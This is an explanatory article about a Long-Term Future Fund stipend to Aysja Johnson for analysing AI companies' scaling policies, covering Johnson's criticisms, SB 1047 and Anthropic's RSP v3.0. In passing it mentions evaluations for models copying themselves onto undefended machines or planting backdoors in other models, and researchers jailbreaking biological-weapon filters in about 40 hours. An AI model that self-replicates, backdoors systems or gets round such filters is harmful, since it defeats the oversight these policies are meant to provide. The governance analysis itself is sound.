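# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2025 stipend to Aysja Johnson for analysing AI labs' scaling policies

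## The grant, the fund and the policies to be studied

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used donors' money to make grants for reducing global catastrophic risks, in its later years mostly risks from artificial intelligence. It operated from 2017 to 2026 within EA Funds, a set of charitable funds that grew out of the effective altruism movement. In the first quarter of 2025, the LTFF recorded a $100,000 grant to the researcher Aysja Johnson for a "1.5 year stipend for thorough investigation and analysis of AI lab scaling policies". A scaling policy is a company's published rules for testing its AI models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds.

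That line is close to everything public about the terms of the grant. It includes no list of companies, promised publication or stated reason. Johnson had publicly criticised the policies in 2024, but the entry calls the work "analysis" and is not, on its own, evidence that the fund was paying for a critique.

Over eighteen months, $100,000 comes to about $5,560 a month, or $66,700 a year. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (Linch, 2024), an appeal for donations by one of the fund's managers, estimated that $1 million bought roughly ten person-years of work and gave about $100,000 a year as the typical stipend. Johnson's rate was two thirds of that. The entry doesn't state the hours, so the difference could reflect part-time work, a cheap place to live or a small request.

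The entry's wording comes from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that reports matching the grant to one row in a 1,628-row snapshot of the fund's database. The wiki's copy of the row has not been confirmed against the original. EA Funds' *Grants Database* counts 1,591 grants between 2017 and 2025, 37 fewer than the snapshot. The difference may only mean that the snapshot is from another day or that the two sites count differently.

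The date of the grant is less certain than the amount. The matched row gives the round as "2025 Q1" and the year as "2025", which the wiki renders as "January". The fund's calendar makes January doubtful. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, Linch, calebp and Habryka (2024) set a deadline of 15 February 2025, promised decisions by 31 March and expected to pay out most of the money by the end of April. They also planned to answer older applications before 1 February and fund the most urgent of them quickly, so a January decision was possible. But the application page at the time ruled out any grant that ended after 31 August 2025, and calebp did not announce that the fund had lifted this restriction until 11 February. An eighteen-month stipend starting in January 2025 would have exceeded the limit by ten months. A decision in February or March fits the published rules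 better, unless the fund made an exception.

The end date is also inferred. The entry is usually read as eighteen months from January 2025, which would end in mid-2026. If the period is counted from an April payment, it would end around October 2026.

### How a scaling policy works

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *The current state of RSPs*, a reference post written a little over a year after Anthropic's policy, describes an RSP as a plan for assessing risk and a plan for safety practices that vary with the results. By then, several more companies had committed to publish such policies by February 2025, the month the LTFF's round closed to applications, so anyone proposing to study the policies that winter could expect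 a good deal of new material.

A company starts by describing an ability that would make a model dangerous. In the Anthropic policy in force at the start of 2025, one such ability was giving significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. This level of ability is called a capability threshold, and a model that reaches it should have stronger safeguards.

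The company then has to find out whether a given model has reached that point. It uses evaluations, which test whether a model has a particular ability. Testers can't have people make weapons, so they use stand-ins, such as written questions about laboratory procedure or trials in which one group works with the model and another has only the internet. Because testers can also fail to draw out an ability that a model has, companies try to test early and repeatedly. Anthropic's schedule called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computation spent on training, adjusted for better methods) or after six months' worth of improvements by other means.

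If the company cannot show that the model is still below the threshold, it must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic groups these into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. ASL-3, the tier for the weapons threshold above, combines protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) with measures against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers.

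A scaling policy needs a pause commitment in case a model is ready before its safeguards are. This is a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place. Without this commitment, the policy still has some use as a work plan, but the company can miss its own deadlines without consequence.

The three companies handled this last step differently. OpenAI's original framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas of risk. The company promised to release only models that scored medium or lower with protections in place, and to keep developing only those that scored high or lower. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework left the company more discretion. If a model came close to a threshold before protections were ready, the company would either put development or deployment on hold or adopt additional protocols. Anthropic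 made the most explicit promise to pause, but later revised it.

The arrangement's appeal is partly political. *The current state of RSPs* points out that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on what to do if a particular one does. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in thirty years can sign the same document, since the sceptic believes it will impose no burden for a long time.

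Each step calls for judgement, and in early 2025 the companies made most of these judgements themselves, including which thresholds and evaluations to use. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Outsiders could read the policies and the companies' test reports, but usually had no access to the tests. A "thorough investigation" would presumably have to work within these limits.

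Johnson's earlier research was in a different field from corporate governance. In 2021, Johnson published a study with Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and Todd Gureckis at New York University on how people solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid problems that the AI researcher François Chollet devised to test abstract reasoning. Participants saw a few examples of a transformation, then had to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Their average success rate across the study's forty puzzles was 84%. What a test result shows about an underlying ability is an open question in both fields. Johnson also wrote an article for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future course of AI.

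### What is public about the fund's reasons

The fund has published no known explanation of this grant. A few years earlier it probably would have, because its managers used to write signed accounts of their decisions, some of them very frank. The fund's payout report *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, includes a grant of $100,000, the same amount as Johnson's, to Aryeh Englander, who wanted to go half-time at a Johns Hopkins laboratory and take a PhD. Evan Hubinger, the manager responsible, called the grant "quite marginal". He listed ways it could be a mistake, then explained that Englander would need the degree to lead an AI safety project at the laboratory. In the same report, Adam Gleave recommended $35,000 for Joe Collman, but noted Collman's limited tangible output so far and warned that concrete results would count for more in any renewal. Readers of those entries can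 see what the fund hoped each grant would achieve and check later whether it did, but Johnson's row doesn't include that information.

The change began in that report, where Bergal and colleagues announced that public reports had become optional for grantees. In EA Funds' *December 2021* payout report, the managers expected to write only one sentence about most grants from then on, because they were short of time, and more about large or especially interesting ones. The grants database, which gives a project summary, a name and an amount for each public grant, replaced much of this reporting and left the managers more time to evaluate applications.

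In their report on January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 52 grantees who wanted no public report of their grants, which totalled $1.41 million. Johnson's grant is listed publicly, so the missing rationale seems to reflect the fund's ordinary practice more than a request for secrecy. The grant was fairly large, at more than two and a half times the average of about $37,000 across the 327 grants the fund paid out in those sixteen months. By the standard the fund's managers set themselves in 2021, it was a candidate for an explanation longer than a sentence.

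What remains is general reasoning. None of it mentions Johnson, and it cannot establish why the managers chose this project.

Linch published an appeal on 3 December 2024, about two weeks before the fund announced its Q1 round, arguing that one function of the LTFF is to provide independent money to balance the influence of AI companies. The companies pay for a large share of technical safety research through their own staff, Linch argued, and people who hope to work for a company become less inclined to criticise it. Other large funders often have real or apparent conflicts of interest, because their donors hold investments in AI companies or their leaders are friendly with the people who run them. Linch thought the LTFF was far from a sufficient counterweight, but that having one independent funder was much better than having none.

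A stipend for an outsider to examine the companies' safety promises fits this argument closely. But Linch was mostly defending technical research and expert communication, and reading corporate policies is an extension of that. Linch was also raising money, and a fundraising appeal is better evidence of how a fund wants donors to see it than of how its managers ranked a particular application.

The size of the grant also makes sense, because most major funders, by Linch's account, would not make grants below some hundreds of thousands of dollars, which left a single researcher asking for $100,000 with few places to apply. The announcement of the Q1 round listed independent researchers and writers among the people the fund often supported, and Linch and colleagues expected the clear majority of projects to concern existential risk from AI. They also warned that more good projects were now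 seeking money and less was available for many of them. If Johnson's application went through that round, the managers were reconsidering how high to set the bar for funding at the time.

In 2023, one fund manager scored each application, others could add their own scores, and the fund approved the application if the average cleared a threshold. Johnson's score and the name of the manager who handled the application are not public.

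Most of the LTFF's managers were part-time by design. They spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted to fund, such as technical research, AI policy or running an organisation, and a minority of it on grants. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, argued that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with that work to develop deep views of their own, and that without such views they find it hard to back a promising idea that others overlook.

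A commenter under the post, writing about the fund's final payments, pointed out that in so small a field many of the people who receive money will be friends or former colleagues of the people who hand it out. Any fund that recruits its judges from among its potential grantees has this problem. A published rationale is one of the few checks on it, so the shift to one-line entries is a greater loss than it may have seemed in 2021.

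### The fund's closure

The LTFF no longer exists. A notice on EA Funds' website, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, directs applicants and donors to a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Transformative AI Fund*, dates the new fund's launch to 11 August 2026. The LTFF's managers announced that same day that they had decided to close the LTFF.

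Parikh gave several reasons. Few others were making grants in AI safety when the LTFF began in 2017, but by 2026 other funders had set up large programmes. The managers also had other work that they thought more valuable. The reason most relevant to a grant like Johnson's was legal. Parikh wrote that a meaningful share of the grants he was most excited about were "legally complex" for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that runs EA Funds. His examples included grants to individuals and work adjacent to policy. Such grants took disproportionate time, and he found himself adjusting what he would consider to suit the charity. He described this as a matter of preference and did not fault the charity for its caution.

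Johnson's stipend was a grant to an individual. It is less clear whether it was also "adjacent to policy", since Parikh was probably thinking of government policy and Johnson's subject was rules that companies write for themselves. Nothing public suggests that this grant caused any trouble.

About $3.7 million was left in the fund. Parikh and the other managers kept control of roughly three quarters of it, for existing applicants and for projects in Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that fellow manager Oliver Habryka had just started. The remaining quarter went to the Transformative AI Fund as seed money. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, the new fund's main focus includes AI governance, and it accepts applications from individuals and typically grants between $10,000 and $150,000. A proposal like Johnson's would still be eligible there, but a new full-time team would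 judge it, and Parikh had argued against that model of grantmaking.

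## Johnson's criticism of the policies in 2024

Johnson criticised the policies in comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate, under the account name aysja. The account is probably Johnson's, because the first name is very rare and the LTFF later paid Johnson to study the subject of the comments, but neither Johnson nor the fund is known to have confirmed this.

The documents Johnson was answering give rough dates for the comments. The comment with the main argument about Anthropic's policy replies to an essay of 3 September 2024, so it was written no earlier than that. A comment on Google DeepMind's framework must be later than May 2024, and one on OpenAI's later than December 2023. The comment on SB 1047, a California bill, was up by 28 July 2024, when someone linked to it under a post by Linch, the LTFF manager, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The link appeared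 months before the grant, but it doesn't show that anyone at the fund took the criticism into account.

### Discretion after a triggered test

The September essay is *The Checklist* (2024) by Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic. It sets out what Anthropic, or a company in a similar position, would have to get right as AI approaches and passes human ability. Bowman wrote that nothing in it was a firm commitment by the company. Johnson disagreed with much of the essay but thanked him for making it clear enough to disagree with.

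Johnson began with Anthropic's strategy. Bowman thought the company's safety work depended on access to the most advanced models, and called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the time being, within the limits of the RSP. Johnson asked why a company slightly behind couldn't do the same research. Bowman's essay gives a partial answer that Johnson didn't address, which is that Anthropic could show the industry that safety is commercially practical by staying near the frontier while being demonstrably safe. Whoever is right, a company with this strategy loses a lot by stopping.

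Suppose testers find that a model can insert a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later, into another language model. Some employees will see a warning, while others will say that the model could never carry out a real plan or that the result was a fluke. Nobody understands the inside of the model well enough to settle this, so Johnson expected the interpretation to be mostly guesswork by people whose employer would be hurt by any pause. Johnson wrote that a long enough pause could kill the company and attributed the point to Bowman. Bowman's own claim was milder. He wrote that a clearly unwarranted pause would bring "a huge cost" and threaten the company's credibility. Either way, the company would have a strong reason to read unclear results as reassuring.

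Johnson also quoted the RSP's requirement that, if a model triggered a test before the next tier of safeguards was ready, Anthropic "pause training and analyze the level of risk presented by the model". The company was to determine "whether the evaluation was overly conservative" or the model really was close to the next level of risk. Johnson took this to mean that one of Anthropic's first steps after a model triggered a test would be to question the test. Johnson concluded that the policy had no clear red lines and hardly constrained Anthropic's ability to scale.

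One of Johnson's examples was self-replication. Nick Joseph, a cofounder of Anthropic and its head of training, discussed it with Rob Wiblin in *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*, an interview recorded in May 2024. He said that one of the company's tests was whether a model could copy itself to a completely undefended machine. Wiblin understood the alarm level to be success in half of the attempts, though Joseph didn't remember the exact figures. At that level, a model that succeeded six times out of ten would set off the alarm, and the safeguards might still be months away.

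Suppose Anthropic pauses training and a team reviews the result. One member might point out that real machines have defences, and that a model with a 60% chance of success at each of five such steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time. Joseph made a similar point when he said that spreading in the wild would probably take a very high success rate. Another member might reply that a model with some success can learn quickly from it. Joseph also said that going from 10% to 70% is often easier than going from 0% to 10%. Both arguments are sound, but they support opposite decisions. If the team accepts the first, training presumably resumes with no new safeguards. Under the rule Johnson wanted, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready, whichever argument the team accepted.

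Johnson's reading of the clause is too harsh in one respect. The clause first required Anthropic to halt training, at its own expense, before anyone had decided what the test result meant. Johnson quoted this requirement in the reply to Bowman but gave it little weight, and elsewhere left it out, writing that the RSP "commits to practically nothing" when a model triggers a test. That misdescribes the clause. The objection is stronger when applied to how the pause ends. Johnson wanted it to end only when the safeguards were in place, but the clause also let it end if Anthropic decided that its own test had been too strict.

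Anthropic designed its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, so that the company would have time to act. Joseph called the tests "yellow lines" and said they had to be easier than the dangerous ability. A test with a safety margin will produce some false alarms, which is a reason to allow a review. A company that could never dismiss a false alarm would sometimes stop for months over a harmless model.

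Safety margins are the best reply to Johnson's worry about guesswork, because they make a single mistake less dangerous. If Anthropic wrongly dismisses the first alarm, the model should still be some way short of the dangerous ability. But margins don't do much to limit a company's discretion. A wider margin makes it more plausible to say that an alarm came too early, and a company that says so several times in a row has used up the margin. No one knew how wide the margins should be, either. Bowman hoped that better forecasts would move their design from "guesswork to reasonably confident science", and perhaps allow narrower margins.

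Joseph left it unclear in his interview which rule Anthropic meant to follow. He said that after a model passes a yellow line "you should reevaluate", but also that the company would then need to put all the safety measures in place. If the second was the real rule, most of Johnson's objection fails, but the clause reads more like the first. Joseph also explained why the tests weren't easier still. He said the company might trip one, look at the model and conclude, "This isn't really dangerous." He meant this as a reason to set tests carefully, but it is close to what Johnson feared.

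Bowman had discussed the problem of false alarms before Johnson wrote. *The Checklist* lists four ways to get an RSP wrong. Rules that are too lax leave unacceptable risks, and rules that are too strict cause needless pauses. Vague rules build little trust, and rules that are too detailed too soon commit the company to "needless costly busywork". These are reasonable concerns, and they explain why no company would agree to pause at the slightest warning, but not why the company with the most to lose should decide whether a particular pause is needless. Bowman also wanted a triggered test to come with clear evidence, ideally "unequivocal 'smoking gun' results", partly because Anthropic would have to convince outsiders. Johnson predicted that Anthropic would not treat anything less than unequivocal evidence as a reason to stop.

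Evan Hubinger, the LTFF manager who wrote up Englander's grant in 2021, later became head of alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. When a critic, apparently not Johnson, said that the RSP left its conditions for pausing unclear, Hubinger replied that they were "very clear". He pointed to a commitment in bold on the policy's second page, a list of safety procedures that Anthropic had to meet for ASL-3 models or else pause, and a definition of ASL-3 based on evaluations. He added that he thought the safeguards were insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. His reply is a good answer to the claim that the policy committed Anthropic to nothing, since a reader could tell what was supposed to start a pause. But it doesn't address Johnson's main point, because even if the definition of ASL-3 is clear, the company can still decide, after a model meets it, that the test was too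 strict.

### The LeCun test

Bowman wanted a policy that would work even if the person running it didn't share its concerns. He proposed what he called the LeCun test, presumably after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing fears of catastrophe. In the test, another leading developer adopts a copy of Anthropic's RSP as binding policy and puts it in the charge of someone who thinks worries about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are mostly "bullshit". If the policy is well written, outsiders should still expect the developer to behave safely, or at least be confident that any failure will be "very visible and accountable". Bowman compared this to a company that doesn't expect to be hacked but follows a common cybersecurity standard anyway, and gets some real protection from it.

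Johnson thought this was a good test and that the RSP was far from passing it. The sceptic would run the testing, and a half-hearted tester can get a clean result from a dangerous model. The sceptic would also run the review after a triggered test, and could decide that six successes out of ten on an undefended machine meant very little.

Johnson's main evidence here was Joseph's interview. Joseph accepted that "there is a lot that is left up for interpretation" and that the policy relied on people at the company applying it in good faith. He said that whether testers had tried hard enough to bring out an ability depended on a researcher "actually trying their best". This is strong evidence because Joseph was a senior insider who liked the policy and had no reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

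Joseph did name whistleblower protections, pressure from public discussion and, eventually, regulation as checks. When Wiblin suggested outside auditors, Joseph said he would feel more comfortable with them, but that there was not yet an established profession that everyone would trust to certify a model. The whistleblower protections are weaker than they sound because a whistleblower needs a broken rule to report, and an employee who thought that Anthropic had wrongly dismissed a triggered test would be reporting a judgement that the policy allowed the company to make.

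Johnson said little about the second part of Bowman's test, visible failure, but the two complaints differ on it. Outsiders can at least object if a company publishes a triggered test and its reasons for dismissing it, but if its testers didn't try hard enough, there is no triggered test to publish. Insufficient testing was Joseph's biggest reservation about Anthropic's policy. "No negative result is final," he said, since a better researcher might succeed where the last one failed. Johnson's complaint about the quality of testing is therefore harder to answer than the one about reinterpreting results, although Johnson wrote more about the latter.

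Bowman wrote that Anthropic should aim for its RSP to pass the LeCun test, but he didn't claim that it already did. Johnson's reply ends by asking how the company expected to get there, what evidence would count as a red line, and what would convince Anthropic that a very capable model was safe. Bowman's essay had addressed the last question, though probably not in a way that would satisfy Johnson. For ASL-4, the tier above ASL-3, he didn't expect to be able to specify in advance which tests a model must pass. Anthropic would instead write a safety case, a report arguing from evidence that a system is safe in given circumstances, and judge it against high-level criteria. That may be the honest approach when nobody knows what the right tests are, but it requires more judgement by the company as the models become more dangerous.

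In another comment Johnson called Anthropic's approach "a vibe check", arguing that if the company's staff could reinterpret the tests, all that remained was trust in its culture. In a related exchange, another commenter wanted the people who assess risk inside AI companies to hold as much company equity as other employees. Colleagues would then see them as loyal, and a warning that hurt the share value would be credible because it would cost them money. Johnson thought this was backwards. The assessor should estimate the risk, Johnson argued, and the company should then do what it had said it would do. Johnson considered the system already broken if the outcome depended on how loyal the assessor seemed.

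Johnson also had a reason not to take the culture on trust. Johnson thought Anthropic had at least insinuated that it would not push the frontier of AI ability, and had then done so. Johnson asked why anyone should rely on the RSP if that understanding meant nothing. The evidence for the insinuation is thin. Johnson cited public remarks but said that the most representative evidence came from Anthropic employees, whom Johnson thought it bad form to name. Elsewhere Johnson objected, fairly, when Anthropic's defenders appealed to private facts they couldn't share, and readers have much the same problem with evidence from unnamed employees.

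### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's framework was easier for Johnson to criticise. The company had acknowledged that the framework contained no commitments, explaining that the science was at an early stage and best practices would need to evolve. Johnson quoted one of its central lines, in which the company promised to "formulate a response plan" when a model reached the evaluation thresholds. Johnson called this "a baseline of zero", because the company had promised only to do something, without saying what.

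"Zero" is a slight exaggeration, since a pause was one of the framework's options. But the company could instead choose "additional protocols", which could mean almost anything.

The defence that the science is young has some merit. A company that fixes precise rules too early may have to withdraw them, and Joseph worried that doing so would damage Anthropic's credibility. That justifies leaving the details of a safeguard open, but Johnson was asking only for a statement of what would make the company stop or, failing that, what it needed to learn before it could say. DeepMind's explanation included neither. Johnson also argued that if nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, that is a better reason not to build them than not to make promises about them. Johnson wrote that no lab had yet said exactly what would cause it to stop, and that without some idea of when commitments would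 come, the companies were asking for "a blank check".

Johnson's comments on OpenAI are narrower and more tentative, and concern its promise to release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Johnson first took this to mean that OpenAI would not release a model that passed the medium threshold. In a later comment, Johnson agreed with another reader that a "medium" score sounds like the model has crossed into the medium zone, but thought OpenAI meant "at most medium". On that reading, OpenAI could release a model that scored medium in every area of risk, but not one that scored high in any.

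This second reading seems right, though Johnson offered it only as a current interpretation of a text that was "fairly confusing" and should have been clearer. The two readings are a whole risk level apart, and the sentence was OpenAI's main promise about what it would release. The score also took safeguards into account, so OpenAI could still release a model that was "high" on its own if it judged that its protections brought the risk down to "medium". Johnson raised a similar question about another OpenAI test report, asking whether certain results came from before or after the model's safety training. Results from after the training would be more worrying.

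### SB 1047

In July 2024 the question became whether the law should rely on policies like these. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. A forum post, "What is SB 1047 *for*?", explained the theory behind it. When tests showed that a model was dangerous, the developer would have to show the government how it would keep the model safe. In the bill's original version, the state's attorney general could reject a bad plan and stop the company from building the model. The state could therefore act before harm occurred, as a food inspector can close a kitchen before anyone falls ill, instead of relying on a lawsuit afterwards.

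Axios (2024) reported that Anthropic did not support the bill but had sent a letter proposing changes that could lead it to reconsider. According to The Nation (2024), the most significant change was to replace "broad pre-harm enforcement" with a requirement that developers write safety plans as they saw fit. If a model then caused a catastrophe, and a plan that fell short of best practice had contributed to it, the developer would share liability. Anthropic called this a "deterrence model". Anthropic argued in the letter that AI safety was too new for prescriptive rules, and that state agencies might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

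Johnson called the letter "quite bad", arguing that Anthropic's proposals were in effect a bid to continue voluntary governance and that its own RSP showed how weak such governance was. Johnson granted that the government might well be wrong about what works, but said that Anthropic might be too, and that it also had an incentive to play down the risks. Since both were guessing, Johnson preferred to rely on the government, because it wasn't racing to build the technology.

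Johnson's more original argument was that Anthropic's letter undermined the company's own strategy. Anthropic had said that aligning advanced AI might prove essentially impossible, and that its role would then be to sound the alarm. Johnson estimated that this fallback made up about a third of the company's case for its own safety value. But an alarm is useful only if someone can act on it, and American governments rarely restrict companies over harm that hasn't happened yet. Johnson argued that Anthropic was weakening its fallback by opposing powers to act early. The letter's point about the young science doesn't answer this, because it concerns which standards to set, while Johnson was asking who could stop a company once it had raised the alarm.

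Johnson was less fair about Anthropic's position, dismissing it in the comment as plain lobbying against regulation. The same letter offered support if the legislature amended the bill, and The Nation described it as the nearest thing to industry backing. Wiener welcomed most of the proposals, though he was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. Still, the letter seems partly at odds with Joseph's statement two months earlier that "ultimately" strict requirements would need regulation. The two positions are compatible if regulation should come later, so Johnson's question to DeepMind about timing is worth asking Anthropic too.

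Johnson thought the plans that SB 1047 would have required were "basically fake" and should not become the bedrock of regulation. Johnson was replying to a commenter who had heard people worry that the plans were fake and that the law would cement them. Johnson shared that worry but did not think the labs should therefore work things out for themselves first. They were already doing that while racing to build AGI, and Johnson considered this close to the worst case. Johnson preferred a poor but enforceable rule to the status quo.

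Hubinger reached a similar practical conclusion but was more hopeful. He also thought the existing policies were insufficient, but expected that writing them into law would make stronger rules easier to pass later, as AI's growing economic effects created new chances to legislate. Johnson feared that weak plans would become a permanent foundation. Neither expectation was tested, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and the companies' policies remained voluntary. The bill's sponsors had already softened it. Under the amended version, a new state board could only have advised, and stopping a model would have taken further political work.

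## What happened during the grant, 2025 to 2026

Johnson's only known public writing from the grant period is a long LessWrong comment, posted from the aysja account, about Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. The comment replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the policy. It must have been posted between 24 February 2026, when Karnofsky's post appeared, and 1 April, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited aysja with the comment's opening objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). No post or report by Johnson from 2025 or 2026 is known on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. Johnson may have done other work without publishing it, since the grant entry included no commitment to publish.

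The policies changed a great deal in the same period, and the changes are a test of what Johnson had claimed in 2024.

### Anthropic reaches ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic added the protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had no proof that the risk was high, and it still had no compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial.

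The results were unclear, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. This counts against Johnson's expectation that the company would read unclear results as reassuring. But the decision was easier than the one Johnson had in mind, because the safeguards were ready and Anthropic could adopt them and release the model at once.

Anthropic had also just made one of the requirements easier to meet. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May, days before the company announced the protections, changed the part of ASL-3 on theft of model weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, objected that Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights from employees with access to the systems that process them. He thought a safety policy wasn't supposed to work by weakening requirements at the last minute. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt wasn't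 sure it was, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had that access, and criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

Karnofsky later gave an account of the security work that supports Greenblatt's case. He wrote that staff had disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard was for. Some thought it should stop even a sophisticated technical employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it was not meant to cover such insiders. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without its main new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If he was right, the requirement was hard to meet mainly because of the insiders. The standard did need clarifying, since staff read it in two ways, but Anthropic chose the easier reading just when it needed to comply.

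The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) that the company had changed a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. He argued that it had now released an ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4. An Anthropic employee called this false, since the policy named two ASL-4 thresholds and the company had tested the model against both. The thresholds existed, but Karnofsky later acknowledged that the policy had given little detail about the safeguards ASL-4 would require. Lovely added a clarification that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF, though its version history page didn't highlight it. Anyone who wanted to hold the company to its 2023 wording had to compare the documents, which is the kind of work Johnson's stipend could pay for.

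The best evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Karnofsky argued that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons without something like the RSP. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a declared goal and a senior officer who pressed for it. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, doubted that the models were very resistant, and estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model in about ten hours. An Anthropic employee replied that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 measures did not cover. One of the researchers behind the example accepted the correction, but said that they had since got past the biological filters too, in around 40 hours, and that their report had led to a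 fix. Forty hours is a small part of a weapons project, although repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice. Even if Habryka was right about the results, the RSP had changed what people at the company worked on, which Johnson's phrase "commits to practically nothing" leaves out.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published scaling policies, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had helped develop the idea of RSPs.

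### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But the company might lower its requirements if another leading developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

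Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called it the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. The safeguards that the old policy required for dangerous abilities are now mainly recommendations for the whole industry. According to Semafor (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

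Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets goals for the company's safety work. Anthropic can change these goals, but says it will try not to weaken them merely because it failed to meet them. The Risk Reports cover the danger from all its models, including those it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

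Outside review of the reports is required only once models reach a very high level of capability, but Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic aimed to start it immediately. He said impartial reviewers were hard to find because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to groups that might review the reports.

Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea of RSPs in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He began pushing for the new version that February, the month the LTFF's application round closed. Johnson's project and the effort inside Anthropic to drop the pause commitment therefore began at about the same time, but an outsider couldn't have learned of that effort from the published policy.

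Karnofsky's first reason was that Anthropic could not realistically have the next safeguards ready in time. Staff generally understood the old policy to require that, at the higher thresholds, the company protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready except by pausing, possibly for years, or by prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He thought goals worked better when they were ambitious but achievable, as a runner goes faster trying for a personal best than for a world record.

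He also thought that a pause by one company would do little good, because some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. It wouldn't be a convincing warning either, because he expected a long "grey zone" in which Anthropic could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous. He didn't rule out a pause in some future circumstances, but he had little confidence that anyone could specify the right ones in advance. He had hoped that RSPs would lead to regulation, and had never seen a voluntary pause as one of their core aims.

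Karnofsky's remaining reason is close to what Johnson had argued in 2024. Declaring that a model had reached one of the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted the pressure gone. He expected that the company would find it easier to write honestly about risk if it did not face the threat of a pause.

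He may well be right about the honesty, but Anthropic no longer has to stop if it honestly reports that the risk is high. In a second post with the same title, Mowshowitz complained that the company had promised to make a good argument for each release and would itself decide whether the argument was good.

Karnofsky, the new policy's main author, also rejected the idea that an RSP should improve a company where nobody cares about safety, saying this had never been a good goal. The idea is very nearly Sam Bowman's LeCun test, and Johnson had asked how Anthropic expected to pass that test. Bowman supported the revision too, according to Mowshowitz, who quoted him as saying that Anthropic had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. Bowman thought the new commitments still had "some heft" because outsiders could verify more of what the company did.

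### Johnson's reply and the broken promise

Karnofsky presented version 3.0 as a natural improvement on a first draft. Johnson called that "pretty misleading". Johnson wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove its rule to pause if the danger passed a certain point. Anthropic's employees had defended that rule heavily, and people had relied on it, even in choosing careers. Johnson thought dropping it broke a meaningful promise.

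Karnofsky answered that other projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy if only its details could change. He guessed that the claim about reliance was partly true, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

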